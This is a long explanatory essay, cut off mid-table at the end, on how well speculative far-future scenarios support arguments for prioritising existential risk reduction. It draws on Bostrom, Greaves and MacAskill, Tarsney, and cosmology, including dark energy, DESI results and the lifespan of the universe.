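# How far speculative scenarios of the far future can support reasoning about existential risk

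## The argument from a vast future and the kinds of uncertainty in it

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Extinction is the main example, but a permanent collapse of civilisation would also count. Many philosophers who study such events think that preventing them matters more than nearly anything else people could do today, mainly because the people who would never live far outnumber the eight billion or so who would die. Estimating how many would never live requires a scenario, a description of one possible course of the future. It must cover the next thousand, million or billion years, including how long the universe stays habitable, whether people settle other stars, and what else might kill them along the way. Scenarios usually come from models, which are simplified descriptions of how the world works that can be used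 to calculate consequences. Researchers disagree about most of these models and can test few of them soon.

Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), uses "humanity" for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so descendants very unlike us would still count as survivors. "Potential" is harder to define. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether to define an existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value (roughly, the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities). Under the second definition, whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what the future would otherwise have held. For example, an event that confined people to the Earth for ever would be a catastrophe if they would probably have settled the galaxy, but little would be lost if they would have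 stayed on Earth anyway.

### The argument

Bostrom quotes an early version of the argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thinks most people see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he sees it between the two wars. His reason is that civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so a war that killed everyone would prevent nearly all of human history from happening.

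Turning this into advice requires two technical terms, credence and expected value. A credence is a degree of belief in a hypothesis, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. Probabilities of extinction are credences, because we have no sample of civilisations from which to calculate how often they die out. Bostrom therefore takes the relevant probability to be roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence available now. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning £500 has an expected value of £5.

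The argument then runs as follows.

1. If humanity survives the dangers of the near future, it may go on to include vastly more lives than exist today.
2. Those lives would on the whole be worth living, and their distance in time makes them no less valuable.
3. Extinction would forfeit all of them, for good.
4. People alive now can make extinction slightly less probable.
5. The right measure of an option with uncertain results is its expected value.
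6. So even a very small cut in the probability of extinction has enormous expected value, more than the best things people could do for the living.

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, call a close relative of this argument the standard argument for longtermism, and they grant that its premises face reasonable objections. Longtermism here is the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on effects on the far future. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), whose contributors include both supporters and critics, uses the word for a milder view, roughly that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, defines the far future as starting 1,000 years from now, while Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use a boundary of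 about 100 years.

The argument focuses on extinction rather than other ways of improving the far future because most effects of present acts seem to fade or become unpredictable over time. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and accept it for some decisions. They argue that extinction is an exception because it belongs to a small class of persistent states, conditions that the world tends to stay in once it has entered them. An extinct species does not come back, and they argue that a surviving one has a long expected life ahead of it, so making survival more likely has a lasting effect. Their argument requires both claims to be true. Tarsney makes the same point when he lists what such a strategy needs: the better state must be significantly better, people must be able to make it more probable, it must last once reached, and the worse state would also have to last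 if people did nothing.

### What a large payoff does to a small probability

Suppose a fund can pay for a vaccination campaign that will save 1,000 lives, or for a safety programme that will lower the probability of extinction this century by one in a billion. Ten billion people live in each century. If humanity gets through the present danger but then lasts only another thousand years, the future holds 100 billion lives, and the safety programme saves 100 of them in expectation. The vaccines win. If humanity lasts ten million years at the same population, the future holds a quadrillion lives (10^15), and the safety programme is worth a million. (The people alive now add about eight lives to its side of the ledger, which shows how little of the work they do.)

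Now suppose the fund has a credence of 99 per cent in the short future and 1 per cent in the long one. The expected number of future lives is then about 10 trillion, and the safety programme is worth about 10,100 lives, ten times as many as the vaccines. About 99 per cent of that value comes from the long future, which the fund thinks very unlikely. The vaccines become the better choice only if the credence in the long future falls below about 0.09 per cent.

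Real versions of the argument have the same structure. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50 per cent credence that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, whereas a 1 per cent credence in a much longer and more populous future can multiply it by a hundred. Their most restricted estimate is 100 trillion future lives. On that estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is equivalent to saving a million people. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, one way to reach 100 trillion is to assume a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

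The argument can fail on other inputs, as an example from Greaves and MacAskill shows. Their benchmark for helping people alive today is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves about 0.025 lives per $100. If there are 100 trillion future lives at stake, the chance of catastrophe from artificial intelligence is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion of spending removes 0.001 per cent of that chance, then the spending saves 0.001 lives per $100, and bednets do 25 times better. Greaves and MacAskill think it unreasonable to hold all three of those numbers at once. But they concede that there is little objective guidance on the key quantities and that the matter is contentious, so the argument depends heavily on which credences count as reasonable.

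### Where the argument needs a model

The premises that distant lives count fully and that expected value is the right measure belong to ethics and decision theory, so astronomical evidence cannot settle them. The premises that the future may be vast and that extinction would forfeit it are claims about the universe and civilisation.

They depend partly on how much of the universe anything leaving the Earth could reach, and on how long stars and planets there stay usable. Cosmology bears on both. They also depend on how fast and how far civilisation expands; Tarsney builds one model in which it spreads between the stars and another in which it stays on Earth. Finally, they depend on how long civilisation lasts once it has escaped the present danger. With a steady one-in-ten chance of destruction every century, it can expect only about ten more centuries, however long the stars burn, and the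 fund in the example would again face a thousand-year future and choose vaccines.

The claim that extinction forfeits everything also assumes that nobody else would use what we left behind. If other civilisations would fill the same space, the loss is smaller, or at least different. Finally, the argument places people alive today near the beginning of a long history. Some philosophers find that position suspiciously special, and treat it as evidence that the history will be short or that we have misunderstood where we are.

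### Wrong numbers, wrong models and missing possibilities

A family spending the summer in a cottage that gets its water from an old well wants to know how long the water will last. They treat the well as a tank that holds between 40,000 and 60,000 litres. They use 500 litres a day, so they estimate that the water will last 80 to 120 days. The range comes from parameter uncertainty, which means that they do not know the right numbers to put into their model. A better measurement of the well would narrow the range.

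But the well may be fed by a spring rather than being a closed tank. If the spring supplies 500 litres a day or more, the level never falls and the water lasts as long as the spring does. Not knowing which model is right is called model uncertainty, and measuring the well more carefully does not reduce it. A family that had narrowed its estimate to between 98 and 102 days could still be wrong by years. Thornley's *Summary* of Tarsney's paper draws the same distinction between doubt about the value of a quantity, such as the yearly probability of an event that undoes the good an earlier intervention did, and doubt about whether to adopt the model in which people settle other stars.

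Meanwhile, a slurry pit on the farm up the hill has begun to leak towards the well. Nobody in the cottage knows the pit exists, so neither of their models includes it. The water may be undrinkable even while the well is full, in which case the number of days was the wrong thing to estimate. This is unawareness, which means not having thought of some of the relevant possibilities at all. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of imaginary longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have worked to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, because the benefits of a scientific revolution would not have occurred to them.

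*Don't know, can't know* (2011), an article on risk analysis, uses a finer classification, with five levels of uncertainty. Three lie within the model: uncertainty about chance events (a pipe may burst tonight even if the family understands the well thoroughly), about parameters, and about which model to choose. The other two lie outside the model and cover inadequacies that analysts acknowledge and those they do not know about.

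People can know that they are unaware of something without knowing what it is. The family could set aside a credence of 5 per cent for "anything we haven't thought of", and Greaves and MacAskill recommend a catch-all of this kind. They hold that unawareness calls for no deep change in expected-value reasoning, since what matters is whether a choice is rational given one's assessments at the time. But the family has no number of days to multiply the 5 per cent by, because it could stand for a second well behind the barn or for the slurry. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, thinks the standard framework is ill-suited to choices that depend on futures nobody can conceive of. A catch-all records that the list is incomplete, but does not by itself show whether the missing possibilities favour a choice or count against it.

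### Possible, probable and important

A scenario can be speculative in several senses, and it may be speculative in one but not another. One sense is that the scenario contradicts itself. For example, if people stay on Earth for a million years while their numbers double every century, there will be 10,000 doublings, and long before the end there will be more people than the planet has atoms. But consistency is an easy test, and a great deal of science fiction passes it.

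Tested theory provides stronger support, but it often covers only part of a scenario. In one scenario, humanity survives until the growing heat of the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, which Tarsney puts at some 500 million years away. Well-tested physics supports the prediction about the Sun, but not the assumption that humanity will survive that long. Tarsney notes that the figure is conservative as an estimate of how long our civilisation *could* survive, but might be very optimistic as an estimate of how long it *will*.

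The parts of a far-future scenario also differ in whether they can be tested. The family with the well can mark the water level at bedtime and look again in the morning; if it has risen, there is a spring. Astronomers can similarly check some parts of a scenario by observing older stars. No such check exists for the parts about what people will do, and Tarsney knows of no body of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead that would show how good such forecasts are.

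The number and variety of alternatives a scenario has been compared with also matter, and comparison with one very different future is a stronger test than comparison with five similar ones. Greaves and MacAskill tabulate six futures, on the Earth, in the Solar System and across the Milky Way, each with and without digital minds, and say that these do not exhaust the possibilities. In all six, civilisation fills its region to carrying capacity. A future in which population peaks around 2100 and then declines indefinitely, which some demographic writers expect, appears only in a footnote.

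None of this yet establishes how probable space settlement is. Greaves and MacAskill observe that there is no known scientific obstacle to it, and conclude that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain it will never happen. They ask the reader to imagine learning that our descendants had spread across many solar systems, and to compare the surprise with that of winning the lottery. The comparison supports treating settlement as more probable than a jackpot. But a jackpot may be a one-in-ten-million event, and the example of the fund and its vaccines required a credence of nearly one in a thousand. A larger imagined future lowers the credence required. Greaves and MacAskill see the danger in that, so they also run their argument on estimates that exclude space settlement. Whether tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs should decide anything is a separate dispute, about what philosophers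 call fanaticism.

An improbable scenario can be important to a decision. In Bostrom's example, a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion is unsafe for you if you cannot tell, even if it is empty. A probable scenario can also matter little to the result. In the fund's calculation, the thousand-year future has 99 per cent of the credence but contributes 1 per cent of the expected lives. People know a fair amount about lions, including how often they turn up in caves, so they can judge whether the risk is worth worrying about. There is no such record for a civilisation that lasts ten million years. Bostrom is right that a probability can be hard to quantify without being negligible, but such a probability can also be too small to matter. The fund cannot determine from any evidence now available whether its credence in the long future ought to be 0.5 per cent, which favours the safety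 programme, or 0.05 per cent, which favours the vaccines.

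## How large and how long the future could be under rival cosmologies

The fund's calculation used a long future of 10^15 lives. Some published estimates reach 10^45 or more, mostly because they assume that people, or minds like people, settle around other stars and stay there for as long as stars shine. The estimates therefore depend on how many lives a star can support and on cosmology, which limits how many stars anyone can reach and how much time remains.

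### What goes into an estimate

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked how many lives humanity forgoes for each century that it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies to which ours belongs. His calculation has three inputs:

- The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
- A planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform 10^42 operations per second.
- A human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second, so a computer could simulate one person for each 10^17 it has to spare.

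Multiplying the first two figures gives 10^55 operations per second. Dividing by the third gives enough capacity for 10^38 simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives.

The second input depends on energy. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, and on Bostrom's figures a star supports 10^25 simulated minds, so each mind gets about 40 watts. A human brain runs on roughly 20. The simulated minds therefore need not be especially energy-efficient, but supporting that many requires capturing a star's whole output, whereas the Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's. Bostrom also gives a more cautious version without simulated minds, in which 10^10 biological humans live around an average star and 10^23 in the whole supercluster. That leaves about 4 × 10^16 watts of starlight per person, nearly all of it unused.

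Astronomers have measured the Sun's output, and they can estimate the number of stars well enough for this purpose, since an error of a factor of ten hardly matters to a number like 10^38. The other inputs are assumptions. The figure of 10^42 operations comes from a manuscript about computers that would use molecular nanotechnology, and neither the computers nor the technology exists. The figure for the brain is an estimate of how much computing would reproduce what neurons do, and it is a further claim, in the philosophy of mind, that a simulated brain would have experiences. Bostrom simply assumes 10^10 biological humans per star. A later calculation, reproduced in *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, puts a billion people around one star in ten, which averages a hundredth as many per star.

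Greaves and MacAskill take their six futures from *How many lives does the future hold*, in which Newberry estimates the duration of each future and its number of lives per century.

| Where people live | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
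| Solar System, with digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

The third row gives 10^19 biological people around a single star. Bostrom's cautious estimate is 10^10, a billion times smaller, although both figures are presented as conservative. Multiplying ten billion people by the two billion times more sunlight that Greaves and MacAskill say the Solar System offers gives roughly the larger figure. No observation favours either estimate, because they reflect different guesses about how much of a star's light people would choose to use. For digital minds, the two sources are closer, at 10^23 and 10^25.

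A billionfold disagreement does surprisingly little damage to the case for a vast future. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10^24, and a credence of one in a trillion in the Milky Way scenario without digital minds is enough to produce it. Their low estimate, 10^18, requires a credence of only one in a billion in the Solar System scenario, even with zero credence in anything larger. The weak point is that credences that small may not mean anything, and a better estimate of lives per star would not help resolve that.

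The Earth rows cover a million years, about the lifespan of a typical mammal species. The Milky Way rows cover ten trillion years, until stars stop forming, which presupposes that the universe stays hospitable for that long.

### How far anything can travel

Since 1998 most cosmologists have accepted that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. They call the unknown cause dark energy. In the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, dark energy has the same density everywhere and at all times, a value called the cosmological constant (Λ). Because this density stays the same while matter thins out, distances between groups of galaxies eventually double every 12 billion years.

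That doubling limits how far anything can travel. On a map of the galaxies drawn to today's scale, a light signal leaving now covers about 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years. By then all the real distances have doubled, so the light covers only half as much of the map in the next 12 billion years, and the amount halves again with each later doubling. The total, 8.7 + 4.3 + 2.2 + …, never exceeds 17.3 billion light years. The exact limit is a little smaller, because the expansion has not yet settled into regular doubling. If the universe expanded at a steady pace instead, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, so light would cover the same distance on the map during each one and eventually reach any galaxy.

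Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives the limit as 16.5 billion light years and calls everything inside it the affectable universe, the region that something leaving Earth now could ever reach at or below the speed of light. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies, under 5 per cent of those we can see. It has between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, at least a hundred million times as many as Bostrom counted. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the same boundary at a redshift of about 1.8, where light reaches us stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field photograph lie beyond it.

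About three galaxies move permanently out of reach each year, or one part in five billion of the reachable volume. Ord calculates that a delay of a million years loses 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, 100 million years loses 2 per cent, and a billion years loses 20 per cent. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group will be within reach, the 55 or so galaxies, including ours, that gravity holds together. Because delay loses so little, Ord thinks waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a successful launch by one part in five billion. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2003, judging that a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

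Speed matters much more than timing. Travellers who average a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a tenth as far as light could, and so a thousandth of the volume. Not everything they reached would be useful to them. Ord notes that 98 per cent of matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread very thinly between the galaxies. But stars release less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, while dropping matter into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent, so more energy may be available than Bostrom's calculation, which is based on starlight, suggests.

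### Thinking in the cold

A civilisation that outlasted the stars would have to live on stored energy in an ever colder universe. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, argued that it could do so for ever. According to Prospect's *The science of eternity*, he would not consider a collapsing universe because it "gave him a feeling of claustrophobia". He assumed a universe that expands for ever, and in 1979 nobody had evidence that the expansion was accelerating.

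His argument assumes a scaling law under which creatures adapted to lower temperatures live more slowly and use less energy per thought. If each thought takes place at half the temperature of the last and uses half as much energy, and the first uses one unit, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds two units however many thoughts there are. Each thought takes longer than the one before, but there is no deadline. Thinking could therefore continue forever on a finite supply of energy, by the same arithmetic that confines travellers to a finite region.

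Krauss and Starkman replied in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* in 2000, when the evidence for acceleration was new. An accelerating universe surrounds every observer with a horizon, which gives off faint radiation whose temperature never falls. Nothing can get colder than that radiation without a refrigerator, which uses energy. The energy needed for each thought therefore eventually stops falling, and a finite store runs out.

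Krauss and Starkman argued that conscious life must end in *any* cosmology, a much stronger claim than the one people often attribute to them, that acceleration refutes Dyson. Expansion thins out matter and radiation faster than machines can gather them, so even in a universe without such a horizon, a civilisation collects only a finite amount of energy. Hibernating between thoughts requires an alarm clock, which uses power and eventually fails. Computing without giving off heat is possible in principle, but a mind with finite memory must eventually either erase something, which gives off heat, or repeat thoughts it has already had.

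If Krauss and Starkman are right, Dyson's scheme would fail even if the acceleration stopped. Ord thinks the scheme may just be possible without acceleration, because structures could then grow without limit while their parts stayed in contact. This disagreement matters to anyone who wants an infinite future, but much less to the argument about extinction, since Krauss and Starkman allow that a civilisation's conscious lifetime could be astronomically long.

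A finite store of energy might still support far more computation if it is used after the universe has cooled. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that advanced civilisations might already be saving their fuel and sleeping until then, which would explain why we see no aliens. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through the hot season. It rests on Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy proportional to the temperature. Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. According to Ord, that temperature will fall for another 1.4 trillion years, until it reaches the minimum set by the horizon, about 10^-30 degrees. The same fuel would then power about 10^30 times as many erasures. If minds are computations, a gain of that size would outweigh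 every other factor in the population estimates.

In 2019, Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel accepted Landauer's principle but objected that the hypothesis assumes a computer can get rid of its disorder only by heating the cosmic background. The universe today is full of systems that are far from maximum disorder, and any of them can absorb the computer's disorder instead. For example, if a box contains one molecule and its owner knows the molecule is in the left half, letting it spread through the whole box yields just enough work to erase one bit at the box's temperature. In a colder box, erasing the bit takes less work, but the molecule also yields less work, by the same proportion. One bit of order is therefore enough to erase one bit at any temperature, so if a civilisation erases bits by using up order, it gains nothing by waiting for the universe to cool.

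Even someone who rejects this objection should not use 10^30 in a population estimate. Ord mentions the objection without taking a side. He treats the figure only as an upper bound, because hardware that works reliably at such temperatures may be impossible and the machine would have to run extremely slowly to avoid warming itself.

### Whether dark energy is constant

The 16.5 billion light years, the 150 billion years before isolation and the temperature floor all depend on dark energy staying constant. The best current reason to doubt that it does comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the hot gas of the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a particular distance apart. DESI maps millions of galaxies, and its researchers measure how large that distance looks at different redshifts to work out how fast the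 universe was expanding at different times. They combine the results with measurements of the radiation from the Big Bang and with catalogues of type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness indicates their distance.

Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. A cosmological constant has *w* = –1 at all times. To test whether *w* changes, they fit a straight line, *w* = *w₀* + *wₐ*(1 – *a*), where *a* is the size of the universe relative to today. In March 2025 the DESI collaboration reported that a changing *w* fitted the combined data better than a constant, at a significance of 2.8 to 4.2 sigma depending on the supernova catalogue. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a mismatch of at least 2.8 sigma about once in 200 times, and one of at least 4.2 sigma about once in 37,000. Physicists usually want 5 sigma before they announce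 a discovery.

Because the result changes this much with the choice of catalogue, there is reason to suspect the catalogues. The 4.2 sigma figure came from the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae. When the survey's researchers recalibrated them in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2025), it fell to 3.2 sigma. They had improved how brightness is compared between telescopes, retrained the model of how a supernova brightens and fades, and corrected a numerical approximation. They translate 3.2 sigma into odds of about 5 to 1 for changing dark energy, which they call "only a weak preference". Someone who started out undecided should still give constant dark energy a credence of about one in six.

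The other two catalogues have since moved towards the same value. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) reports 3.2 sigma with the reanalysed Pantheon+ catalogue, up from 2.8 before the reanalysis, and 3.4 with Union3.1. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) reports 3.3 for Union3.1 and treats the new agreement as a stronger and more unified case against ΛCDM. The agreement does remove one ground for doubt, since the result no longer depends much on the catalogue. But the three combinations are not independent confirmations, because they all use the same DESI distances and a flaw in those would affect every one. The significance is also sensitive to calibration, since recalibration lowered the strongest result by a whole sigma.

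Even if the change in dark energy is real, it would not tell us what dark energy will do next. Ord sorts the possibilities by *w*. If *w* stays between –1 and –1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies are ever within reach, much as in ΛCDM. Above –1/3, that limit disappears. If *w* falls below –1 and stays there, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms in what cosmologists call a Big Rip. The recalibrated Dark Energy Survey fit gives a present value of about –0.80, which is in the first range but rising. If the fit's straight line continued into the future, it would cross –1/3 when distances are about 65 per cent greater than now. But there is no good reason to extend the line, because cosmologists chose it as a convenient summary of the past and no observation can test it beyond the present.

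### A universe that lasts 33 billion years

Predicting the future requires a physical explanation of why *w* changes. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, offer one with two ingredients. The first is an axion, a hypothetical and extremely light particle whose field fills all of space. The field behaves like a ball on a slope, with the expansion of the universe acting as friction. While the expansion is fast, friction holds the ball in place, and the field's energy acts just like a cosmological constant. As the expansion slows, the ball begins to roll, and the field's energy eventually thins out roughly as matter does. The second ingredient is a true cosmological constant, which is negative in their best fit.

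In units where the total energy density of the universe today is 1, the best fit gives 0.28 for matter, 2.33 for the axion and –1.61 for the cosmological constant. The last two add up to the 0.72 that astronomers observe as dark energy. Matter and the axion will keep thinning out while the cosmological constant stays the same, so the total will eventually reach zero and the expansion will stop. On these numbers, that happens about 11 billion years from now, when distances are 1.69 times what they are today. The universe then contracts and ends in a big crunch about 20 billion years from now, at an age of 33.3 billion years.

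How much rests on the –1.61 is easiest to see from a simplified version of the model, in which the axion behaves exactly like matter from today onwards. Writing *L* for the size of the negative constant, the lifespan in billions of years is

13.8 + 14.5 × (2π – 2 arctan √*L*) / (3√*L*).

With *L* = 1.61 this gives 30.9 billion years, close to the result of the full calculation. With *L* = 0.1 it gives about 100 billion, and as *L* approaches zero the lifespan grows without limit. The data constrain *L* only weakly. Averaged over all the values that fit, the constant is –0.69, for which the full model gives a lifespan of 40.3 billion years. The margin of error around that average extends to zero, and Luu and colleagues acknowledge that zero, which would mean no crunch, is consistent with the data.

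The sign of the constant is uncertain too. When Luu and colleagues let their computer search try constants of either sign, it settled on the ordinary positive value of about 0.7 and never explored the negative ones, even though the best of those fit better. They therefore analysed the two cases separately and concentrated on the negative one, citing the 4.2 sigma evidence that dark energy changes, which has since dropped to 3.2 sigma. They say the lifespan depends on the observations being confirmed and on their model being right. One possible test is to measure *w* when the universe was less than 23 per cent of its present size. Their model keeps it at –1 in that period, whereas the straight-line fit puts it at about –1.3 or lower. They expect a test soon, but the measurement will be hard because dark energy made up only a few per cent of the total energy at that time.

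A credence of a few per cent in something like this crunch seems reasonable, and 33 billion years is best read as an example of what such a model can produce. Whether a nearer end should change what anyone does now depends on how fast civilisation would spread before then. In the population table, the Earth and Solar System rows stay the same, because they all cover less time than the remaining 20 billion years (2 × 10^8 centuries). The Milky Way rows shrink by a factor of 500, and the one without digital minds falls from 10^36 lives to 2 × 10^33. Bostrom's and Newberry's estimates of how many people can live around one star differ by far more than a factor of 500.

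The crunch would be much harder on a civilisation that planned to wait for the universe to cool. Space would cool only to about 1.6 degrees above absolute zero before it began to warm again, so waiting 11 billion years would reduce the energy needed to erase a bit by a factor of 1.7 at most. According to Prospect's description of the end of a collapsing universe, light from the stars rushing together would then make the sky hotter than the stars' interiors and destroy them.

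## Two models of civilisation's growth and what follows from mixing them

A collapse of the universe in 20 billion years would matter to today's choices only if much of what is at stake in them would otherwise come after the collapse. We can check this using Tarsney's comparison of two uses of the same money under two models of the future, one in which civilisation settles other stars and one in which it doesn't. He then works out what someone unsure which model is right should choose.

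### What a million dollars buys

An organisation can spend $1 million either on public health in poor countries or on preventing existential catastrophe, for instance through research on new pathogens. Tarsney bases the first option on vitamin A supplements, which save a life for about $3,000 according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. The million then saves about 333 lives, or 10,000 healthy life-years at 30 years per life. Tarsney uses that amount as his unit of value, so the health grant is worth 1 and the safety grant is better if its expected value is above 1.

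In the model, the safety grant's only effect is to raise the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney calls this increase *p* and gives it a deliberately low value. He thinks the probability would rise by at least one percentage point if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years. Five billion people working full-time would put in 10^16 hours over that period. The grant pays for 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of that total, so he sets *p* at two trillionths of one percentage point, which is 2 × 10^-14.

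Even if the grant saves humanity, its effect will not last for ever. Suppose civilisation survives because of the grant but destroys itself in a war 50,000 years later. From then on, the world is as empty as it would have been without the grant. Or suppose that without the grant humanity would have died out, but a new intelligent species would have evolved on Earth 30 million years later and built its own civilisation. From that point, there would have been a civilisation either way. Tarsney calls the war and the new species nullifying events, because after either one it no longer matters whether the grant worked. The arrival of settlers from another planet would be a third example.

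He writes *r* for the expected number of nullifying events per year and assumes it stays constant. The probability that none has happened after *t* years is then *e*^(–*rt*). If *r* is 0.0001, or one event every 10,000 years on average, the grant's effect has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years.

### If civilisation spreads to the stars

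Tarsney calls his first model the cubic growth model. The expected value (EV) of the safety grant is

EV = *p* × ∫ [*vₑ* + *vₛ* × *n*(*s*(*t* – *tₗ*))] × *e*^(–*rt*) d*t*,

where the integral runs from *t* = 0, a thousand years from now, to *t* = *T*, when the universe can no longer support life. The other terms are:

- *vₑ*, the value produced on Earth each year. Tarsney uses 600,000 units, which is one healthy year for each of six billion people.
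- *vₛ*, the value produced around each settled star each year. He uses 30,000 units, or 300 million people per star.
- *s*, the speed at which settlement spreads, a tenth of the speed of light.
- *tₗ*, the date at which settlement begins, which he sets to zero.
- *n*(*x*), the number of stars within *x* light years of the Earth. Out to 130,000 light years, the far edge of the Milky Way, this is the volume of a sphere of radius *x* times a density *d* of 2.2 × 10^-5 stars per cubic light year. Beyond that the density drops to 2.9 × 10^-10, the average for the Virgo Supercluster.

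For each year, the equation multiplies the value on Earth and around every star reached so far by the probability that no nullifying event has yet occurred. The integral adds up these yearly results. Multiplying by *p* turns the value of survival into the value of a tiny increase in its probability. Tarsney sets *T* to 10^14 years, the time at which the last stars burn out.

The equation becomes much simpler if the settlers stay within the Milky Way and the Earth's own contribution is small enough to ignore. After *t* years they have reached (4/3)π*ds*³*t*³ stars. The integral of *t*³*e*^(–*rt*) over all future time is 6/*r*⁴, so

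EV ≈ *p* × *vₛ* × (4/3)π*ds*³ × 6/*r*⁴ = 8π*pvₛds*³/*r*⁴.

With Tarsney's values this comes to about 3.3 × 10^-16 divided by *r*⁴.

The fourth power makes *r* the most influential number in the model. If nullifying events become ten times rarer, the grant's effect lasts ten times as long on average. In that time the settlers travel ten times as far, reach a thousand times as many stars, and benefit from them for ten times as long, so the value rises ten-thousandfold. Doubling the speed of settlement multiplies the value by only eight, and doubling the population around each star doubles it.

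The approximation becomes inaccurate when civilisation is likely to last longer than it takes to fill the galaxy. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers reach the far edge of the Milky Way after 1.3 million years, and beyond it stars are about 76,000 times sparser. For an *r* of one in a million, the approximation gives 330 million units, whereas the full equation gives 47 million.

Tarsney's star count is crude within the galaxy too. He treats the galaxy's stars as spread evenly through a sphere rather than a flat disc, so he undercounts the ones near the Earth, which settlers would reach first. He also assumes that every star produces its full value as soon as settlers arrive, which ignores the time they would need to develop it. The first error lowers his estimate and the second raises it, but neither matters much when the results vary by factors of thousands.

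### If civilisation stays at home

In the second model, the steady state model, the stars drop out of the equation:

EV = *pvₑ* × ∫ *e*^(–*rt*) d*t*.

The integral now ends after 500 million years, when the Sun may have made the Earth too hot. Unless *r* is extremely small, the result is close to 1.2 × 10^-8 divided by *r*, so making nullifying events ten times rarer only multiplies the value by ten. Even if *r* were zero, the safety grant would be worth no more than 6 units.

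The two models therefore have very different break-even points. With expansion, the safety grant is the better choice if *r* is below 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. Without expansion, *r* has to be below 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years.

Tarsney considers the first threshold to be at the high end of plausible long-run rates, but it is close to some estimates of the danger today. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave humanity an even chance of surviving the century, or an annual risk of 0.0069 if the risk is constant. Most of the other published estimates he knows of imply an annual risk of at least 0.0001. If danger at the level Rees described continued indefinitely, the health grant would be clearly better even with the whole galaxy available. The comparison therefore depends on whether the risk falls, and Tarsney does not build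 a fall into either model. He regards one as plausible but speculative, and prefers assumptions that make the safety grant harder to justify.

The second threshold is hard to meet because a new intelligent species might evolve if humanity vanished. If that took 50 million years, replacement alone would add 0.00000002 a year to *r*, which already exceeds the threshold. The safety grant would then lose even if our own civilisation were indestructible. Tarsney thinks a replacement rate above the threshold is plausible, although he knows of no research that narrows it down.

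But the Earth-bound model fails so badly partly because its population never grows beyond six billion. Tarsney calculates that the safety grant would be the better choice at any *r* below 0.006 if *p* were 10^-10 and the Solar System produced 100 times as much value as the Earth does today. Newberry's estimate is much larger, at 10^19 people living in the Solar System at once, and would make the grant worth 20 units for every year the civilisation lasted, with *p* still at 2 × 10^-14. A civilisation could therefore have an enormous future without interstellar travel, by settling densely around the Sun, and neither of Tarsney's two models covers that possibility.

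### Averaging the two models

Someone who is unsure whether civilisation will expand can weight the grant's value under each model by their credence in that model, as the fund did with its short and long futures. This is called model averaging. Suppose the organisation believes that *r* is 0.00001 and has a credence of 10 per cent in expansion. The safety grant is worth 33,200 units with expansion and 0.0012 without it, so the average is about 3,320. The Earth-bound model contributes almost nothing to this average, although it has 90 per cent of the credence.

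The table gives Tarsney's results for a range of rates. The last column shows the credence in expansion the organisation would need to choose the safety grant, if it knew *r* and used the same value in both models.

| Nullifying events per year | Units with expansion | Time for 99 per cent of that value to arrive | Units without expansion | Credence in expansion needed |
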